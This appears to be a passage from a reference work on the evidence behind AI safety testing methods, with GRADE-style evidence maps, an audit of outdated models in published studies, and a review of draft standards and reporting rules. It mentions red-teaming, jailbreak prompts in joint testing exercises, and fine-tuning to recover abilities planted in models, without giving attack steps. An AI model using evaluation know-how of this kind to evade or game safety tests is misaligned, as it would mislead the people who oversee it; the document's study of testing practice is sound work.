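| Publication bias | Studies with disappointing results are missing | Inventors of elicitation techniques choose their own benchmarks |

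*Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists three reasons to raise a rating: the effect is large, more of the intervention produces more of the effect (a dose-response gradient), or any remaining confounding would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

GRADE requires judgement, and BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* acknowledges that two people could reasonably rate the same evidence differently. GRADE requires them to give reasons, so that others can see where they disagree. Researchers have also adapted GRADE to animal studies, as *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* describes. Animal studies resemble experiments on models with planted flaws, because in both cases the main doubt is whether the result carries over to the real target.

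### Which outcomes to use

A proposal for evidence maps in AI safety included a mock-up with 13 policies, such as taxation, sanctions and treaties, and columns for data, algorithms and compute, the main inputs to AI progress. The ratings were placeholders. A commenter argued that such maps are useful once a field is settled enough to agree on outcomes, and was unsure what those outcomes would be in AI safety.

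That is a serious objection to a map of policies that alter the rate of AI progress, since people disagree about which rate would be best. It is weaker for a map of testing methods. People with very different views about AI can agree that a test should find real faults and give similar results when someone repeats it. Five outcomes would cover most of what testers want:

- *Valid failures found* is the number of distinct harmful behaviours that a test reveals and that hold up when someone checks them.
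- *Distance from a known truth* is the gap between the test result and a value that researchers already know, such as a planted ability. In tests of maximum capability, a higher valid score also counts as closer to the truth.
- *Repeatability* is how closely results agree when the same team or another one repeats the test.
- *Prediction of incidents* is how well a result forecasts failures after release.
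- *Cost* is the money, labour and computing needed for a useful result.

Even with these definitions, two teams may define harm differently and count different failures as valid, so a map would have to record each study's definition. Outcomes can also conflict, since a cheaper test may predict incidents less well. Keeping them in separate columns lets users decide which matter most.

### A worked map

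The map below rates the evidence on these outcomes for 15 design choices. The ratings are this reference's own judgements of how certain the evidence is about each choice's effect, good or bad, compared with the usual alternative. Experiments that changed one setting and held the rest fixed start with a rating of high certainty, as randomised trials do. A dash means that none of the studies described so far measured the outcome well enough to rate.

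| Design choice | Valid failures | Known truth | Repeatability | Incidents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the model, not only prompting it | – | Moderate | – | – | Very low |
| A more elaborate scaffold | – | Low | – | – | – |
| A larger token budget | – | Moderate | – | – | Low |
| Open-ended questions, not multiple choice | – | Sensitivity only | – | – | – |
| A judge checked against human labels | Moderate | Moderate | – | – | – |
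| More specific red-team instructions | Low | – | – | – | – |
| Expert attackers, not the public | – | – | – | – | – |
| Automated attacks, not manual ones | Very low | – | – | – | Very low |
| Wider coverage of harms | Very low | – | – | – | – |
| More independent tests | – | – | High | – | – |
| Replayed conversations, not selected prompts | – | – | – | Low | – |
| Laboratory trials, not written tests | – | Low | – | – | Moderate |
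| Access beyond a chat window | Moderate | – | – | – | – |
| Auditors assigned and paid by a neutral body | – | Low | – | – | – |
| More time, or more frequent retests | – | – | – | – | – |

The next table gives the main studies and reasons behind each rating.

| Design choice | Main studies | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Greenblatt and colleagues; Hofstätter and colleagues; Taylor and colleagues | It recovers planted abilities, but natural ones may differ. The cost rating rests on one team of testers. |
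| Scaffold | Starace; METR | One study has missing runs and unequal tools, and the other found no clear effect. |
| Token budget | AISI; McFadyen and colleagues | Gains vary by benchmark. Cost is mostly in tokens, not money. |
| Open-ended questions | Gringras | Scores changed, but there was no known right answer for the score. |
| Checked judge | Eiras and colleagues; Wan and colleagues; *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Judges make large errors, but human labels are imperfect too. |
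| Specific instructions | Feffer and colleagues | One AI judge counted the successes, and no people attacked. |
| Automated attacks | Mulla and colleagues | Users chose their own method, and times included breaks. |
| Wider coverage | *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*; Inozemtseva and Holmes | The evidence concerns ordinary software and is mixed. |
| Independent tests | Kaur; Miller | The benefit follows from probability theory. |
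| Replay | Williams and colleagues | One company tested it and corrected errors after seeing the outcomes. |
| Laboratory trials | Hong and colleagues; METR | One trial had a wide interval. Its $1.9 million cost is far above that of a written test. |
| Deeper access | Sheshadri and colleagues | Control over prompts exposed more planted flaws, while internal data helped little. |
| Neutral assignment and payment | Duflo and colleagues | The trial was randomised but concerned pollution. |

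The token-budget rating shows how much these ratings depend on judgement. The experiments start with a high rating, which drops one level for inconsistency because the gain from a larger budget ranged from 0.3 to 11.9 points. But testers already ran the software benchmarks with large budgets, which partly explains the small gains there. Only unexplained differences count as inconsistency, so a reviewer who found this explanation sufficient could leave the rating at high.

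GRADE also has no starting level for a mathematical proof. The high rating for more independent tests means only that they reduce random variation. They don't correct a faulty judge or a biased choice of prompts.

Seventeen of the 75 cells have a rating, and 11 of those are in the first two columns, so most of the comparative evidence concerns how well tests detect failures or recover known values. Repeatability and incidents have only one rated cell each. None of the studies gave the same model, access and instructions to several independent teams to see how much their results differed. Such an experiment would be fairly simple and would show how far a single team's result can be trusted.

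The rows for expert attackers and longer testing periods are empty. Both are expensive choices to make without comparative evidence, though an empty row doesn't mean the choice is bad. White and colleagues advise organisations that lack evidence for a method to either switch to a better-supported one or collect their own evidence. A red team could collect it by recording who found each failure and when.

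Snilstveit and colleagues call a cell with few or no studies an "absolute gap", and a cell with plenty of studies but no recent, high-quality review a "synthesis gap". The judge row may be a synthesis gap, since several teams have compared automatic judges with human labels. A reviewer could combine the judges' error rates by type of harm, which would cost much less than another experiment.

Unlike a Campbell map, this worked map rates certainty in the findings, which is normally part of a systematic review, and it has no documented search. A blank cell may therefore mean only that a relevant study is missing from the map. A team making a full map would start with a documented search and have two people classify the studies.

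### When the evidence expires

AI models change quickly, so even a good experiment can soon describe systems that few people use. A drug trial can remain useful for decades because human bodies change much more slowly.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far the models tested in published evaluations lag behind the best available ones. They searched a large index of research for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that had tested language models, mostly in medicine or across several disciplines. An AI model extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers for which it was available. They compared the strongest model tested in each paper with the strongest on the market at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of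 150.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers that could be scored, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). The gap grew by about 4 points with each year of publication.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers with usable full text gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The median changes a great deal with this assumption:

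| Assumed delay between testing and publication | Median gap (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |

Among the 746 scorable papers that gave a date, the median was only 3.52 points. These papers may come from more careful researchers, so their median may not hold for the rest. Vague model names add further uncertainty. In 995 of the 12,643 papers from 2025 and 2026, the strongest model was classified as GPT-3.5 or older, mostly because the papers mentioned only "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor treated that name as a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023. With a rule that took the date into account, the overall median fell to 9.01.

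The audit covers applied research, not safety tests. Gringras and Salahshoor note that a gap between the tested model and the frontier doesn't make a finding wrong. A newer model might give the same result. But about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general, so readers may not realise that the findings describe an old model.

In GRADE's terms, an old result is indirect evidence about a new model. How much this matters varies across the map's rows. It matters for token budgets, because newer models gained more from extra tokens in AISI's hacking tests. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so its estimate of uplift may already be too low. The benefit of more independent tests still holds for newer models. The evidence from pollution audits doesn't depend on any AI model, though it was indirect from the start.

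Existing update schedules are too slow for the sensitive rows. White and colleagues recommend updating maps every year and systematic reviews every three years, and 3ie treats an area as a synthesis gap if its reviews are more than four years old. But Gringras and Salahshoor note that leading AI companies release new models every few weeks or months.

*Living* maps and reviews address this problem by adding new studies as they appear. White and colleagues suggest using machine learning to help people find and screen studies. Updates keep the list of studies current, but they can't make an old experiment apply to a new model. If nobody repeats the experiment, its cell will still contain only the old result.

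A map of AI testing would therefore also need a rule for when results expire. Gringras and Salahshoor treat 12 points on the index as roughly one major generation of models, based on four pairs of models that were on average 12.29 points apart. A map could flag a cell whose result depends on the model once the best available model is 12 points ahead of the newest one tested. If the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the experiment would need repeating once the best model scored 154. The cutoff is arbitrary, but the rule would direct money towards repeating important experiments before their results become obsolete.

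### Missing studies, moving drafts and differences between models

Even an up-to-date map can show only the studies its makers find. 3ie's *Evidence gap maps* page describes a search for published, unpublished and ongoing studies, and White and colleagues recommend looking in registries where researchers record their plans. AI developers do much of their testing privately, so a similar search would miss many of their experiments. OpenAI's replay study is the only entry in the incidents column, and no outsider knows whether other companies have tried something similar and failed. Developers could help by listing the comparisons they have run, even if they can't publish the details.

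Publication bias can make an ineffective technique look effective. Suppose 40 teams test a technique that has no effect, using the usual 5% significance level. On average, one will find a significant improvement and one a significant harm, both by chance. If only the team that found the improvement publishes, the map will show one favourable study and none of the other 39.

Excluding preprints would remove some unreliable results, but also much of the evidence on AI testing. Even a rule that admits preprints can be too narrow. Gringras and Salahshoor accepted papers from three preprint archives but excluded other work that had not been peer reviewed. Their rule would exclude METR's scaffold comparison and several of AISI's token-budget studies, which appeared on the organisations' own websites. It would be better to include such work and judge each study by its methods.

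Preprints also change after publication. For example, most of the exploratory findings in Gringras's scaffold study did not hold up after a switch to a different judge. Map-makers should record which version they used and check for revisions at each update. They should also avoid counting the same experiment more than once. White and colleagues mention one Canadian housing study that accounts for about 20 entries in a map of homelessness research. The same could happen in AI research when one experiment appears in a preprint, a conference paper and a company post.

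Finally, an average effect may not apply to any particular model. In Gringras's study, the map-reduce scaffold barely changed the average sycophancy score, because large changes for individual models mostly cancelled out. A reader who saw only the average in a cell would conclude that the scaffold hardly matters. 3ie lets users filter its maps by country and population, and a map of AI testing could offer filters for model, type of task and level of safeguards. Filters can also reveal gaps. The main studies in the judge row all scored written answers to prompts, so anyone who filtered the map for agents on long tasks would find that row empty.

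## How could the evidence guide standards?

People who write standards often have to take a position on choices that nobody has compared, and they have to decide how firmly to word each requirement. Most documents that now cover AI testing are voluntary, and several are still drafts.

### What the documents require

The firmest requirements are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its commitments are worded as things they "will" do. Signatories must show that their model evaluations have internal validity (the result isn't produced by a fault in the test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility. They also commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what realistic misusers could achieve. They must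 bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The chapter gives 20 business days as an indication of adequate testing time.

In the United States, NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks is voluntary. When NIST released it in January 2026, it asked readers which practices were established and which were only emerging. These answers are a rough evidence rating, and a final version could print them beside each practice. Researchers at Princeton University commented that accuracy is not enough as an objective and urged NIST to cover reliability too.

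Ten governments and public bodies, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes. Its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), builds on NIST's draft and words most of its guidance as "should". It is for outside evaluators who run existing, automatically scored tests of capability. It excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, propensity tests and uplift trials, which make up much of the testing that informs decisions about dangerous models.

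Other documents may fill some of these gaps. In November 2026, NIST released a draft on uplift trials, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI is short for "super intelligence". The comment period runs until 22 February 2027. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have begun work on a technical specification for red-teaming, as part 7 of ISO/IEC 42119, their series on testing AI. A technical specification ranks below a full international standard.

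The table rates the support for six of these requirements, using the evidence map's scale where it applies.

| Requirement | Document | Wording | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check an automatic judge against human labels | Network | Should | Moderate |
| Run several trials and report uncertainty | Network | Should | High for reducing or revealing random variation |
| Tune prompts and settings on different questions from the final test | Network | Should | Sound statistical argument, not on the map |
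| Use state-of-the-art elicitation | EU code | Will | Moderate for fine-tuning and token budgets, low for scaffolds |
| Bring in independent evaluators | EU code | Will, with exceptions | Low, from pollution audits |
| Allow about 20 business days | EU code | Indication | No comparative studies |

In this selection, the firmness of the wording doesn't match the strength of the evidence. Signatories of the EU code must bring in outside evaluators, though the evidence for doing so is indirect, while the network only recommends checking judges, which has better support. This may be reasonable, since the network can't bind anyone and outside evaluators may be worth having for public trust even if they find nothing new. But neither document grades its requirements by evidence, so a company with a limited budget can't tell which ones matter most for accuracy.

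A requirement can be well supported even when its numbers are not, as with the rule about separate questions. Suppose evaluators try 20 prompts that are all equally good, and chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest-scoring prompt will, on average, look about 9 points better than it is. Testing it on fresh questions removes this bias. *Best Practice* suggests starting with 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 100 questions, that could leave only 25 for the final test. If none of those 25 reveals a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 11.3%, compared with 3.0% for 100 questions without a failure. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions in each set usually matters more.

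### When standard-makers run the tests

The network has also produced some evidence through three joint testing exercises. The first, in late 2024, tested one open model, Llama-3.1 405B. According to NIST, its purpose was to explore differences in method, not to produce new findings about safety.

The second exercise varied the language. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes tests of two open-weight models in ten languages (Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu). The participants used 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and an AI judge scored the answers. The participants also ran more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 hacking tasks for agents.

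The strength of the models' protections varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the AI judge. The participants concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to the local culture and that human labellers need clearer instructions. These findings support a requirement to check a judge separately in each language. They are less useful for ranking languages by safety, because if a different team labels the answers in each language, a gap between French and Japanese may come from the labellers.

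The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, including Singapore, Canada, France and South Korea. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), they tested for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The participants again focused on methodological problems rather than the models' scores. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, South Korea and Singapore have since completed joint tests of data leakage by agents.

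A fourth exercise could fill the nearly empty repeatability column of the evidence map. Laboratories in other fields send identical samples to many teams and compare the results. The network could give every institute the same model, instructions and budget, all in English, and have each one run the test several times. Let *s* be the standard deviation between runs by one team, and *b* the extra standard deviation between teams. Two single results from different teams should then differ by less than

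1.96 × √(2(*s*² + *b*²))

in 95% of cases. If *s* were 3 percentage points and *b* were 8, the limit would be about 24 points. A standard could then warn readers not to treat a 15-point gap between two teams' results as a difference between models. Nobody knows the real values of *s* and *b* for safety tests, but the institutes already have the staff and the working relationships to measure them.

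### Reporting rules

Readers can compare results only if they know how the testers produced them. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose that evaluators first set their goals, then design the evaluation and write a project plan, and register all of this before they run a test. Evaluators can still change the plan afterwards, but they have to document and justify each change. The protocol covers any kind of AI evaluation, and the paper illustrates it with six cases.

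Registering a plan makes it harder to report only favourable results. Carro and colleagues complain that recent system cards from leading developers give little information about why the developers chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others and left them out. OpenAI's replay study had a registered plan, so readers can tell its original forecasts from later revisions.

*PREP-Eval* relies mainly on experience in other fields, such as medicine and psychology, where registration tends to reduce false positives. But someone has to check that the reports follow the registered plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) checked 67 clinical trials in leading medical journals against their plans and found that 58 had unexplained differences in the outcomes they reported.

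STREAM is a standard for what developers report after chemical and biological tests. Its designers consulted 23 experts and wrote a three-page template. Readers can use it to check whether a report contains enough detail to judge the test, including how the result affected the developer's decision. Like the survey of audit practices, STREAM is based mainly on expert agreement. Its value will depend on whether the extra detail helps readers make better judgements. An experiment could test this by giving readers full and abbreviated versions of the same report.

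Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, try to reduce the work of reporting by collecting existing information automatically. Their system combines benchmark descriptions, records of test runs and model details. It traces each score to a specific part of a benchmark and a scoring rule, so readers can see when a result for "MATH" covers only some of the problems. It also flags missing settings, results that only one party has reported, and disagreements between parties.

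Reuel and colleagues applied the system to more than 100,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. This is the best available measure of how far public reporting falls short:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacking at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Median share of documentation fields filled in per benchmark | 10.7% |
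| Pairs of model and benchmark that only one party has reported | 98.2% |
| Groups of results from several organisations that differ by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% |

Where developers and third parties had both reported results, the developers' records had none of the settings filled in, compared with 16.6% for third parties. Some of this may come from how the records were collected, because a setting can appear in the original report and still be missing from the shared records. The low median also partly reflects a long list of fields that Reuel and colleagues don't expect anyone to complete. The figures cover public benchmarks in general, so they don't measure compliance with STREAM or the EU code. Even so, voluntary reporting seems unlikely to produce comparable results without some pressure from regulators or customers.

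### How NIST reversed its advice on passwords

For decades, standard computer security advice was to make people change their passwords regularly, often every 90 days, but this requirement failed when researchers tested it. The reasoning was sensible, since a forced change would lock out an attacker who had stolen a password.

Bill Burr, who wrote NIST's password guidance in 2003, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he had wanted data on real passwords but could find almost none, so he had relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s. An administrator reading a rule of this kind can't tell from it that its author was guessing.

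Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested the reasoning directly. They obtained old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at a university that forced regular changes, and tried to work out each new password from an earlier one. Many users had made a small, predictable change. About five guesses at the ordinary login page were enough to break into 17% of the accounts. An attacker who had also stolen the file of encrypted passwords could recover 41% of the new passwords within seconds.

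Regular password changes give limited protection against guessing, even when users choose each new password at random. Suppose an attacker can try every possible password in a year. If the password never changes, the attack always succeeds. If the user picks a new random password each quarter, the attacker covers a quarter of the possibilities each time, and the chance of success is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. More frequent changes can never bring it below about 63%. Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015) concluded in *Quantifying the Security Advantage of Password Expiration Policies* that the benefit is minor at best. Organisations had to weigh it against the time lost and the weak passwords that annoyed users choose.

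In 2017, NIST's revised guidance recommended against requiring periodic password changes ("should not"), and the 2025 revision prohibited requiring them ("shall not"). Both versions require a change when there is evidence that the password has been compromised, which is the situation where the original reasoning holds.

The recommendation came seven years after the university study, and the prohibition came fifteen years after it. Other documents changed even more slowly. The payment card industry's 2022 standard still accepted a change every 90 days as one way to comply when a password is the only protection. The original mistake was understandable, since someone had to write a rule and there were no data. The harm came from failing to mark the rule as provisional or arrange to test it.

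### Requirements that carry their evidence

A standard could avoid this by publishing a short record with each requirement. The two records below are illustrations.

| | Check the judge against human labels | Give evaluators 20 business days |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of the evidence | Moderate | No comparative studies |
| Basis | Several comparisons of judges with human labels | Evaluators' estimates of how long tests take |
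| Where it applies | Written answers, not agents' actions | Outside tests before release |
| Next review | In a year, or when the best model is a generation ahead of those studied | In a year, or when evaluators have published the day they found each problem |
| Evidence that would change it | Judges that stay accurate on new kinds of output | Few new problems after day 10, or many still appearing on day 20 |

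Medical guidelines that use GRADE separate the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. A panel can make a strong recommendation on weak evidence when patients might otherwise die, but it has to explain why. AI standards bodies could do the same for a catastrophic risk.

A standard should say what happens to a requirement if nobody reviews it by the review date. If the requirement lapses, a company that dislikes it can benefit from delay. If it stays in force, it may last as long as the password rule did. One reasonable arrangement is to let expensive requirements lapse when little is at stake, and keep those meant to prevent catastrophic harm until someone produces evidence against them. ISO normally reviews technical specifications every three years and full standards every five, which is too slow for any requirement whose effect depends on the model.

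Researchers can also study the effects of a standard. Lane (2026) addresses this problem in the NIST report *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*.

### Whether to wait for evidence

*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that policy should help produce evidence faster. It calls on governments to encourage testing before release, require more transparency from developers, track harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. On this view, a rule without evidence may impose a heavy burden and fail to address the real problem, as forced password changes did.

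In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept the value of evidence but warn against demanding too much of it before acting, noting that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. They also argue that the available evidence is skewed because companies decide what to disclose and familiar, easily measured harms attract more study than new or diffuse ones. The incidents column of the evidence map, which has a single rating, fits this description.

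Supporters of a high standard of evidence can reply that skewed evidence is still better than intuition, and that the same companies could shape a rule written without evidence. Hasty rules also tend to remain in force. The review date addresses this only if someone has the duty and the money to carry out the review.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell want the first regulations to make it easier to find and study risks, and several of the 15 objectives they list for this overlap with the proposals by Bommasani and colleagues. The two papers still disagree, mostly about what to do when a danger is plausible but nobody has measured it yet. The right response depends on how bad the harm could be, whether a mistake can be undone and how long the evidence would take to arrive.

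### Adopting a method or disclosing it

Much of this dispute becomes easier to settle once regulators separate rules that require a particular method from rules that let testers choose their method but require them to disclose what they did and record data that others can learn from.

Requiring a practice makes sense when the evidence for it is fairly good and compliance is easy, as with checking the judge and reporting uncertainty. It can also make sense when the evidence is weak but the possible harm is catastrophic, which is the best argument for requiring independent evaluators now. When there is no evidence and several options are reasonable, as with testing time or the choice between experts and the public as attackers, requiring everyone to use one option would remove the variation that researchers need to compare them.

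For those choices, a regulator could require each developer to report the setting it used, the hours and money spent, and when and by whom each failure was found. Comparisons between developers would still be observational, because those that choose long testing periods may also have more dangerous models. A regulator that wanted firmer evidence could assign releases by lottery to either 20 or 40 days of outside testing, much as researchers in Gujarat randomly assigned auditors. No release would get less testing than is currently indicated, and after enough releases the regulator would know what testers had found in the extra 20 days.

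Disclosure also has drawbacks. A full list of successful attacks would help attackers, so developers might have to send some details only to a regulator or an institute such as AISI. Writing reports takes staff time away from testing. And disclosure doesn't protect anyone by itself, because a developer can truthfully report that it tested a dangerous model for only two days. The duty to disclose therefore has to come with a minimum level of testing, even if the first minimum is partly a guess.
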